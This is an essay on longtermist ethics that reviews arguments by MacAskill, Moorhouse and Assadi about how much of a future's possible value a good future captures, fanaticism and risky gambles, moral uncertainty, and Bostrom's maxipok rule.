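To show how one flaw could remove most of a future's value, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating that value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Their toy model has *N* factors, each independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Each factor averages ½, so the product averages (½)ᴺ. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. If the 99.9th percentile counts as the best feasible future, a future that beats three quarters of the alternatives has only about 7% of the best feasible value (0.034/0.48).

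The chance that the product of five factors exceeds some value *x* is

1 − *x*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = ln(1/*x*).

A mostly-great future must have a value of at least half of 0.48, which is 0.24. Then *L* is about 1.43, the bracket is about 4.10, and the chance of a mostly-great future is 1 − 0.24 × 4.10, or about 1.5%. If the best feasible future is instead at the 99.99th percentile, as MacAskill and Moorhouse define it, its value is about 0.64 and about 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

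In this model, a single flaw can remove most of a future's value. A future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.78, but its value is 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.08. That is 17% of the value of the best feasible future.

The result depends heavily on how the factors combine. The table keeps five factors and measures every future against the 99.9th percentile.

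| How the factors combine | Value of the best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply independent factors | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Multiply factors that always have the same score | 0.995 | 13% |
| Multiply independent factors that never fall below 0.5 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Multiply independent factors, then take the fifth root | 0.86 | 41% |
| Average independent factors | 0.87 | 69% |

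The factors are probably correlated to some extent, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds is likely to think carefully about population too. But even if they were perfectly correlated, only a small minority of futures would be mostly great. Averaging the factors gives a very different result, because a society that does badly on one can make up for it on the others.

Taking the fifth root of the product (the geometric mean) is a middle case. A zero on any factor still makes the future worthless, as Yudkowsky's example of a universe without consciousness suggests it should. But a score of 0.1 on one factor and 1 on the rest gives a value of 0.63, where the plain product gives 0.1. So someone can agree that losing a good entirely would make the future worthless and still think that having too little of it is a moderate loss.

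### What supports multiplication

Total utilitarianism provides the clearest case for multiplying, because it defines a population's value as the number of people times their average wellbeing. If either is tiny, so is the total. But those are only two factors, and if they were independent and each between 0 and 1, about 17% of futures would be mostly great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that wealth is roughly lognormally distributed, as tends to happen when many independent causes multiply. People who do well on every cause of wealth end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. But the way causes combine to produce wealth is only weak evidence about whether happiness and diversity combine in the same way to make a future good.

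Their example about wellbeing is more relevant. Someone may have good relationships, plenty of money and work they love but suffer from chronic pain or severe depression. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this person's life might be much closer in wellbeing to an average life than to the best lives. That seems right for severe depression, which can take the pleasure out of everything else. The idea seems less plausible for a lack of variety. If a future contained a trillion identical happy people, multiplying by a diversity score of zero would make their happiness worthless, which is hard to accept.

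Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 also means that no future can be worse than extinction, however much suffering it contains. But if negative scores are allowed, two bad factors multiply to give a good result.

The model is also hard to apply to pleasant futures, because the 1.5% figure is for futures that score at random on every factor, whereas common-sense utopia is good in many ways by definition. If it scores 0.95 on four of the five factors and at random on the fifth, it has about a 71% chance of being mostly great. With two random factors the chance is a little over a third, and with three it is about 15%. So the model supports pessimism about pleasant futures only if wealth, freedom and happiness leave several important moral questions open. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list gives some reason to think they do, but nobody knows how many of those questions matter that much.

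### How much better the best uses could be

A society might also fall short without making any obvious mistake, because some other use of its resources would have been enormously better. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call this possibility "extremity of the best". "Valorium" is their name for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy.

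They make the claim precise by comparing two averages of value per unit of resources, assuming that humanity doesn't go extinct soon. Both cover ways that future people are likely to use resources. The first is the average for uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best. The second is the average for ordinary uses, meaning those that do some good but less than 90% as much as the use at the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the best is true if the second average is less than a thousandth of the first.

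On a linear view, a civilisation that used every star in the ordinary way would then achieve less than 0.1% of the possible value. On a bounded view, a civilisation might make up for the inefficiency by using more stars.

MacAskill and Assadi reject one argument for the claim, which is that nearly all ways of arranging matter are worthless, so future people will almost certainly make something close to worthless. They respond that people don't arrange matter at random. Nearly all arrangements of matter also aren't working cars, but General Motors builds working cars.

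The earlier Forethought essay draws an analogy with wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, where a few cases are far larger than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi think such a pattern isn't enough, because a slightly thicker or thinner tail can change the extremes enormously. Value also differs from wealth in that some uses of resources do harm, physics limits how much good any amount of matter can do, and some people will deliberately aim for the best use, which makes it more likely than it would be by chance.

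The most direct evidence comes from people's reports of their own experiences. Dostoevsky described feeling such bliss before his epileptic seizures that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of it. Taken literally, and counting "a few seconds" as five, each second of bliss would be worth about sixty million ordinary ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he would have made the trade.

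Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, looked for a similar pattern in a survey of 97 people recruited online. They asked how many times more intense each person's most pleasurable experience was than their second most pleasurable, and asked the same about pain. The median answer was two for both. If each step doubles the intensity, six or seven steps cover roughly a hundredfold range, and they conclude that the intensity of human feelings probably varies by at least that much.

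This is some evidence that the best experiences are far better than mild ones, though well short of a thousand times better, and it compares the most intense feelings with the mildest, not with ordinary happiness. The answers were also inconsistent. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents gave their two most intense pleasures average scores of 9.3 and 8.4, a ratio of only 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people squeeze extreme experiences together at the top of the scale. But people may also exaggerate when asked for a ratio, a worry Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge.

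Research on perception points the other way. Weber's law holds that the smallest change people can notice is a fixed proportion of what is already there, so someone holding a heavy bag needs more weight added to notice a difference than someone holding a light one. Berkovich and Meiran (2024), in *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law*, found that this holds for emotions when participants were asked about them directly, although all the participants were undergraduates without depression. If felt intensity grows only with the logarithm of its cause, as Fechner's law holds, each tenfold increase in the cause adds the same amount of feeling, so a thousandfold increase adds only three times as much as a tenfold one.

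However, Algom, in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, argues that Weber's law and Fechner's law are logically independent, so evidence for Weber's law doesn't show that feelings grow logarithmically. MacAskill and Assadi add that pleasure might grow slowly within one kind of experience and still differ hugely between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, yet vastly better than eating ice cream.

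As another test, MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to compare two ten-year periods. The first is always as good as their best experiences so far, while the second has three days of the best possible experience and is neutral for the rest. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the first implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the reader's best so far. MacAskill and Assadi think the first seems better, or at least not clearly worse.

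But people may be unable to imagine the alternative. Humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in minutes by being killed, but it can't gain anything as important in that time, so selection for extreme pain was stronger than selection for extreme joy. Other kinds of minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

All this evidence is about experience. If value also depends on appreciating beauty, we have no obvious way to tell whether appreciating the most beautiful possible object as deeply as possible is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi therefore remain agnostic about extremity of the best.

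Their doubt gives little reason to think ordinary futures would be mostly great, because a much smaller gap between ordinary and best uses of resources is enough to prevent that. If ordinary uses are a tenth as good as the best ones, extremity of the best is false by a wide margin. But on a linear view, a civilisation that sticks to ordinary uses still gets only 10% of the possible value.

### Why a good society can seem close to ideal

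Common-sense utopia still seems very good. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their own intuitions strongly favour a guarantee of it over a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. They conclude that this intuition is mistaken and offer a psychological explanation for it.

People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had a better job or a house of their own. When they get it, they soon notice what else is missing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the hedonic treadmill, the idea that people drift back towards their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. Similarly, people who got used to common-sense utopia might start to see how much better it could be, and realise that the ideal was further away than they had thought.

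Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that the evidence for the treadmill is contested. According to *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, almost all studies of this kind of adaptation compare different people, such as lottery winners and accident victims, and look at the effects of a single extreme event.

Even if the treadmill is real, it doesn't show whether the earlier or the later judgement is correct. Someone who longs for a house and later takes it for granted may have overestimated it at first, or may now be failing to appreciate it. The explanation undermines the intuition about common-sense utopia only if people judge something better once they are used to it, but getting used to good things often makes people worse at seeing their value.

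MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the comparison could mislead, because people in a flawed future may never become dissatisfied. They might have designed themselves and their children to be content with mediocre lives, or it might not occur to them that a larger population would be better. Their contentment would then be no evidence that their society was close to ideal. Restlessness wouldn't show that it was far from ideal either, since people on a hedonic treadmill would be restless almost anywhere.

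So the treadmill is a reason to trust the intuition somewhat less, but we can't derive a particular score from it. Someone who thought common-sense utopia was worth 80% of a best feasible future could lower that to 60% in response and still call the utopia mostly great.

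## Whether to risk a good future for a chance at the best

If a best feasible future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, a coin toss between them has an expected value of 0.5. The toss is therefore better than any guaranteed future with less than half the value of the best. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia has 60% of the value of a best feasible future should prefer it to the toss, but should prefer the toss if they think the figure is 40%.

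MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what their pessimism implies with slightly better odds. If they are right, people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. The better odds allow for the possibility that a near-best future is worth only 0.9, since 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

On a linear view, far worse odds are enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. The guarantee is worth at most 1 in 10²². The gamble is worth at least

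0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009,

which is 90 million billion times as much. Even a guaranteed Milky Way full of flourishing people, at one in 20 billion, loses to this gamble by a factor of 180,000. But on the bounded view that gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.8, the guarantee is at least 80,000 times better than the gamble.

The three standards differ most on choices like this. All three rank common-sense utopia above today's world when both are certain, but they can imply opposite choices about whether to risk that utopia. The table shows what people with different aims would choose. For aims that depend on the amount of value, it assumes a linear view.

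| Standard | What someone wants | Guaranteed utopia | 0.001% gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional | The highest average share of the best | At most 1 in 10²² | At least 9 in a million | Gamble |
| Absolute | The most value on average | One star system's worth | At least 9 × 10¹⁶ systems' worth | Gamble |
| Absolute | Humanity living wonderfully, in any numbers | Certain | 0.001% | Guarantee |
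| Threshold | A future at least as good as common-sense utopia | Certain | 0.001% | Guarantee |
| Threshold | A mostly-great future | Impossible | 0.001% | Gamble |

So under the absolute standard, common-sense utopia is safe from the gamble only if extra people add little or no value. In the last row, the most extreme case, someone who maximises expected value on a linear view will turn down the gamble once the chance of success is much below 1 in 10²². But someone who only wants to reach the 50% line will accept any chance, however small, because the guaranteed future has no chance of reaching it.

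### Fanaticism

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that even the tiniest chance of an enormous good can be better than a guarantee of a smaller one. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it more precisely as the claim that, for any guaranteed amount of value and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the guarantee.

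His main example, Dyson's Wager, is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000. If they spend it on bednets, they will certainly save one person from dying of malaria. If they spend it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, there is a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Anyone who adds up value across lives and maximises expected value has to fund the research, even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would have saved a billion people.

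A linear view of the affectable universe isn't fanatical in this strict sense, because the value at stake is limited. It becomes fanatical if people could create unlimited value, and nobody can rule that out.

Wilkinson doesn't think horror at fanaticism is good evidence against it, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are about as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. This is a fair point about Dyson's Wager. It's less persuasive about common-sense utopia, where people are troubled by the 99.999% chance of extinction, which is easy to understand.

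Unlimited prizes also cause a problem that doesn't depend on intuitions about small numbers. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. They win 2 units of value if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. A player should therefore give up any finite amount to play, even though half of all games pay only 2 units. Suppose they play and win a million units. They should hand the million back in exchange for another game, and the same goes for anything else they might have won. So a new game seems better than the old one no matter how the old one turned out, although the two games are identical.

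### The devil's offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) shows that avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. The person accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower again. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

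Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but together they look disastrous. There are only three ways to respond:

- Be reckless: accept that the last ticket really is better than the first. (This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.)
- Be timid: hold that at some point a slight drop in probability matters more than any increase in the prize, however large.
- Give up transitivity: hold that every ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first.

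Beckstead and Thomas say little about the third option, though they accept that the problems with the other two make it somewhat more attractive. It would be awkward for someone who uses the fractional standard, because futures can't be given numerical values without transitivity.

Timidity is harder to defend than it sounds. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can redesign it to have a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is clearly an improvement. The next redesign is also an improvement, raising the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowering the 999 to 998. After a thousand redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original, but a timid person may have to deny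 this.

In the affectable universe, though, the devil could offer only 22 swaps, because 22 tenfold increases are enough to get from one star system to all 10²². With a 0.1% risk each time, the chance of success after all 22 is still about 98%. To bring it down to 0.001%, each swap would have to cut the chance by about 41%. A person could accept every swap at 0.1% risk and refuse the ones at 41%. The paradox therefore doesn't commit anyone to gambling away common-sense utopia unless much larger prizes are possible.

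### Gambles with one's own life

*Beyond Existential Risk* reports straw polls about a similar gamble with one's own life. People generally refused a gamble with a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. If they were right to refuse, the rest of an ordinary life is at least half as valuable as the best life imaginable.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers whether they would trade ten years that are always as good as their best experiences so far for a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neutral on the whole. In their other test, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years. Since 0.1% of ten years is 3.65 days, both alternatives offer nearly the same amount of bliss on average, but only the gamble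 involves risk. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten good years better, or at least not clearly worse, in both cases, so a dislike of risk can't fully explain their reaction.

This is weak evidence, because the polls were informal, and MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that people may have refused because they don't want to die or can't imagine how good the best experiences would be. The questions were also about a single life. Someone could think there is a limit to how good one life can be and still think that a billion good lives are a billion times better than one.

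### Refusing by limiting value

The most direct way to refuse the 0.001% gamble is to hold that value has a ceiling, which can be very high. Common-sense utopia only needs to score more than 0.000009. On a simple bounded view, where each extra star system adds less value than the last, it scores above that if people can reach half of all possible value with fewer than about 111,000 systems. But someone who sets the ceiling that high would still give up the utopia for a 1% chance of the best future. To refuse a 50% chance, they would have to set the ceiling low enough that common-sense utopia counts as mostly great.

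Any ceiling has strange effects close to it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person for whom ten billion years of happy life would be almost as good as any number. A coin toss will give this person either happiness or misery, and they can choose between two versions:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 10¹⁰ happy years | One hour of misery |
| Second version | 10⁸⁰ happy years | One hour and one second of misery |

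The extra happy years add almost nothing, so the person may have to choose the first version to avoid one second of misery.

People with bounded views can also favor long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, a utopia's historians have good evidence that life was wonderful in the past, but they can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of horror. The citizens can either help everyone alive a little, or help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was as good as it seems, the world's value is already near its upper bound, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. On a bounded view, the citizens may therefore do better to choose the option that helps only if the conspiracy theory is true.

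Beckstead and Thomas also object that timid people's choices can depend on what happens in places they will never affect. However, Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics face a version of the same problem. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Now toss one extra coin and define two more games:

- X creates one life if the extra coin lands heads. If it lands tails, X creates twice as many lives as W, minus one.
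- Y does the same with heads and tails reversed.

X has a half chance of creating one life, a quarter chance of three and an eighth chance of seven. That is one life fewer than W at each probability, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. If distant events don't matter, having W both here and in a remote galaxy must be better than having X here and Y there. But however the coins land, X and Y together create 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W lives, as many as two copies of W.

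So a fanatic who thinks only the number of happy lives matters has to accept that distant events affect which choice is best. Russell concludes that every consistent position is very strange, not that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson (2023) replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that a related argument for fanaticism survives this kind of objection.

### Refusing by being cautious

A person could instead accept that value is linear but refuse to take such a big risk. Mild caution is common; many people would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven.

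Refusing the 0.001% gamble on a linear view takes far more caution than that. Under expected utility theory, people can express caution by averaging a function of value that rises more and more slowly. If they average the fourth root of value, they should still take the gamble. If they average the fifth root, they should refuse it, but they should also prefer saving 10 people for certain to a coin toss between saving 300 and saving nobody. The toss would have to offer 320 lives, 32 times as many, to match the guarantee, because the fifth root of 32 is 2.

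MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale also can't represent this kind of caution, because they define a future's value by the gambles that are equally good. If a cautious person ranks the guarantee above the gamble, common-sense utopia gets a higher score. Saying that the gamble has more value but isn't worth the risk requires a separate way to measure value, and Russell points out that not every theory provides one.

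The philosopher Lara Buchak treats attitudes to risk as separate from the value of outcomes. On her theory, a cautious person gives less weight to the chance of doing well, and might, for example, square the probability so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. A 0.001% chance then counts as one in ten billion, which is still easily enough for the gamble to beat a guaranteed score of 1 in 10²². Beckstead and Thomas point out that changing the weights can't prevent recklessness if prizes are unlimited, since a large enough prize makes up for any weight above zero, however small.

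Someone could go further and ignore tiny probabilities altogether, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But every outcome is extremely unlikely if we describe it in enough detail, so we would have nothing left to consider. Beckstead and Thomas's improved version ignores only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. Even so, it implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

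### Ranking the gamble higher and still refusing it

The third way to refuse is to deny that the right act is always the one with the highest expected value. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this view, and Moorhouse did so again in 2026, when he sympathised with the worry that their approach might favour a desperate bet on the best future.

If a government considers taking a 99.999% risk of killing everyone, the most natural objection seems to be that its citizens have a right not to be gambled with, however large the possible benefit.

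The drawback of a rule about which acts are permissible is that it leaves the ranking itself unchanged. Suppose astronomers discover that one of two natural processes is under way but don't yet know which. The first will lead to common-sense utopia. The second has a 0.001% chance of leading to a near-best future and will otherwise kill everyone. No one would be doing anything wrong in either case, so a person who thinks the gamble is better should hope for the second process. Someone who can't accept that disagrees with the linear view itself, and a rule about acts won't resolve that disagreement.

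They also need to know when expected value should guide them. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when the values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. That would allow them to refuse the 0.001% gamble. But the paper doesn't settle how large the values must be before the tool fails, or what to do about a 10% chance, where many people would still want the guarantee.

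### Uncertainty about which view is right

Few people are sure whether value is linear or bounded. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of someone who divides their confidence equally among three views, common-sense utopia averages about 0.533. The views also differ about how bad the worst future would be:

| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
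|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Ceiling and floor | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Ceiling only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

This person should narrowly prefer common-sense utopia to a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, but should take the gamble if the chance of the best future rises to 54%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider a harder choice. A safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we score the near-best future as 1 and the dystopia as the worst feasible future, the options have these expected values:

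| Option | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

To average across a row, the person has to assume that one unit means the same amount on every view. The table makes them match by setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 each time, but that was only a convenient way to write down the numbers. Other differences could serve as the common unit:

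| What counts equally on all three views | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The gap from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to agree on | 167 | 1,667 |

(The units differ from row to row, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.)

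The last method compares the views two at a time. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the two views without a floor, so their worst futures should be equally bad. The good futures seem to be equally good on the two views with a ceiling. Matching the views in these two ways makes the best future 10,000 times better on the view with no limits than on the other two.

A fifth method adjusts each view's values so that they vary by the same amount across possible futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that the two options are then almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

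The safety-focused option wins easily in the first row because the upside-focused option has a 10% chance of dystopia, which accounts for almost all of the −333 on the view with no floor. Someone who rejects the upside-focused option on these figures is therefore doing so more to avoid dystopia than to protect a good future. If that 10% went to extinction instead, the upside-focused option would average 0.7 and win in the first row too.

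### When the universe turns out to be bigger

If the gap between extinction and the best future is treated as equal on every view, astronomical discoveries can reduce the linear view's weight, as those of the 1920s show. Suppose someone divides their confidence equally between a linear view and a bounded one, and has to choose between two policies. Policy A is better by the value of one flourishing star system on the linear view, while policy B is better by 10⁻¹⁵ of the gap on the bounded view.

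If only 10¹³ systems are within reach, policy A's advantage is 10⁻¹³ of the gap on the linear view, so A wins. Suppose astronomers then discover that the affectable universe is a billion times larger, with 10²² systems. On the linear view, the best future is now a billion times better, so A's advantage shrinks to 10⁻²² of the new gap. On the bounded view, the best future was already close to the ceiling, so B's advantage hardly changes. B now wins by a factor of ten million, although the discovery had nothing to do with either policy.

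MacAskill and Moorhouse call this absurd. The methods that use the worst future have the same defect, since a bigger universe has room for more suffering too. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a possible defence. Before learning the size of the universe, people with linear views might have agreed to accept little influence if it turned out small, in return for more if it turned out large. Like Tom's deal with Eve, this defence relies on a bargain that nobody made.

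Measuring value against something of a known size avoids the problem. One of the methods in *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the difference in value between the actual world and one in which somebody also stubbed their toe today, which news about distant galaxies doesn't affect. But under this method, views on which more is at stake can dominate the expected value. Suppose someone gives 1% confidence to the view that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than typical ones, 0.1% to a hundred thousand times, and 0.01% to ten billion times. These views add 10, 100 and 1,000,000 times the value of a typical use to the expected value of the best uses. Unless confidence falls as fast as the claims grow, the total has no limit, as in the St Petersburg game.

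Beckstead and Thomas show that this kind of problem doesn't depend on any particular way of matching the scales. They assume that a person ranks gambles by expected utility, that every moral view the person finds possible does too, and that the person follows those views whenever they agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the person's utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities on each view, with every weight above zero. If utility is unbounded on even one view, the sum is unbounded, so even someone who is 99.9999% sure that value is bounded must be reckless.

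They could avoid this by giving up the averaging. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend "My Favourite Theory", on which people should follow the view they find most likely. A person who is fairly sure that value has a low ceiling could then keep common-sense utopia. But someone with 40% confidence in a linear view and 30% in each of two bounded ones would have to take the 0.001% gamble, despite being 60% sure that it would be a terrible mistake.

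## What each standard recommends doing now

People who want to improve the long-run future have to decide how to divide their effort between preventing catastrophes and improving the futures in which people survive. Nobody today can choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble on something better.

### Maximising the chance of an "OK outcome"

Bostrom advises people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok. Under the rule, the goal is to reach that threshold, and making an OK outcome better doesn't count.

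In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into the part that maxipok counts and the part that it leaves out. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid one. *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the figures if someone wastes the time or money they control, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the figures if they act. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action adds

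(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part existential impact and the second part trajectory impact.

The two parts can have opposite signs, as they do for the world government that would end a 1% risk of extinction but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. If a surviving civilisation would otherwise be worth 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Together they lower expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone who follows maxipok would still support the government, because they count only the existential impact. Someone who maximises expected value would support it only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

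So maxipok is a reliable guide only if trajectory impact is nearly always small. MacAskill and Assadi say this requires an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one close to worthless and the other close to some very high value, and nothing people do can move a future outside them. People must also be able to change the chance of ending up in the worthless cluster, and differences within a cluster must be tiny compared with the gap between the two. If all this is true, no government could make a good civilisation permanently 5% worse, because the civilisation would either make up the loss eventually or end up with almost nothing.

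### Whether futures fall into two clusters

Bostrom expected clusters because he thought good enough civilisations might drift towards the best path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

They doubt that this would happen under an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear any argument that could change their aims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons for doubt that apply to freer societies too. People with very different moral views already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but those things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once people have plenty of them and must decide what to use them for. People's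 views may also be close together only because humanity has done so little moral reflection, just as two people who walk from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles.

Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide, because much of it happened when mistreated groups protested and went on strike. Chickens can't protest or strike, and neither can people who don't exist yet or digital minds designed never to complain.

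Many moral disagreements may come from factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, which very capable AI advisers could correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people who start from different values and reflect in different ways could still end up far apart, and that some won't want to act on their conclusions. They still give some weight to the case for convergence and to the chance that people who disagree will strike bargains. MacAskill once thought that if people survived, the future would on average have less than 1% of its possible value. These arguments led him to raise that to about 10%, and he and Moorhouse later settled on 5–10%.

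Another argument for two clusters relies on how much the possible size of the future varies. One forecaster estimated the highest annual world output in the next billion years and put most of the probability either around 10⁴² trillion dollars, about 10⁴⁰ times today's output, or below 10¹⁵ trillion dollars. If value grows in proportion to output, the larger figure corresponds to about 10⁵⁰ happy people, and everything in the lower group is almost worthless by comparison.

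But this forecasts how much people will produce, not how well they will use it, and the forecaster admitted that tying value to output is highly dubious. A wide range of possible values doesn't by itself create two clusters either. Suppose value could fall anywhere across 40 orders of magnitude, with each tenfold range equally likely. More than 90% of futures would then have less than a thousandth of the maximum value, which looks like a cluster near zero. Yet about 90% of the expected value would come from futures between the two clusters, with between a thousandth and nine tenths of the maximum.

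Futures could also cluster if value has a low ceiling or if the best uses of resources are vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi find the first explanation unpromising and are agnostic about the second.

Their main objection to Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up space. Star systems may be easy to defend, because attackers have to cross huge distances and defenders can put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers want. If so, groups could keep their original shares indefinitely. Suppose people who will use resources superbly get 30% of the galaxies, and everyone else produces nothing of value. On a linear view, this future is worth 0.3, which is in neither cluster. If the chance of survival is 80%, increasing that group's share to 31% raises expected value by 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, about as much as cutting extinction risk by 2.7 percentage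 points.

A reader replied that if a vast number of groups divide up space, the good and bad ones will average out, so all futures in which people survive will have about the same value. That would be true if how well each group turned out were independent of the others. But if they all start with the same institutions or AI systems, a single early decision could raise or lower the average.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who is 60% confident that futures cluster and 40% confident that their value varies smoothly should expect a fair number of futures of middling value. MacAskill and Assadi allow an exception if the best futures would be far better in the case where futures cluster, because that case could then dominate the average.

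Maxipok might still be good advice if the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade in the end, leaving only existential catastrophes with lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi respond that if even global dictatorships fade, the only thing worth preventing is the end of civilisation. A civilisation of AI systems that had replaced humanity would still be a civilisation, so this argument wouldn't support work to prevent an AI takeover, which people who follow maxipok usually see as a priority.

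They also think permanent arrangements are at least as likely as extinction this century. AI systems that enforce a constitution could copy themselves exactly, store backups and check that their goals hadn't changed. A dictator who holds power for only ten years could use the time to secure another twenty, and by then might have AI that can preserve the regime forever.

### In defence of a rule of thumb

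Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to MacAskill and Assadi's forum summary of *Against Maxipok* (2026), objected that they were attacking something stronger than Bostrom's rule. Bostrom had called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. A rule of thumb can't be true or false, and a single bad result doesn't refute it. It should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might realistically follow. Cotton-Barratt thought MacAskill and Assadi had argued quite well against the idea that nearly everyone who wants to do good should follow maxipok, but hadn't shown that people would do better by following their advice instead.

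He also suggested that a weaker form of clustering might be enough. He thought most arrangements that could permanently make the future worse would leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. They would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves, and people who follow maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He accepted some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between one civilisation that uses it well and another that doesn't.

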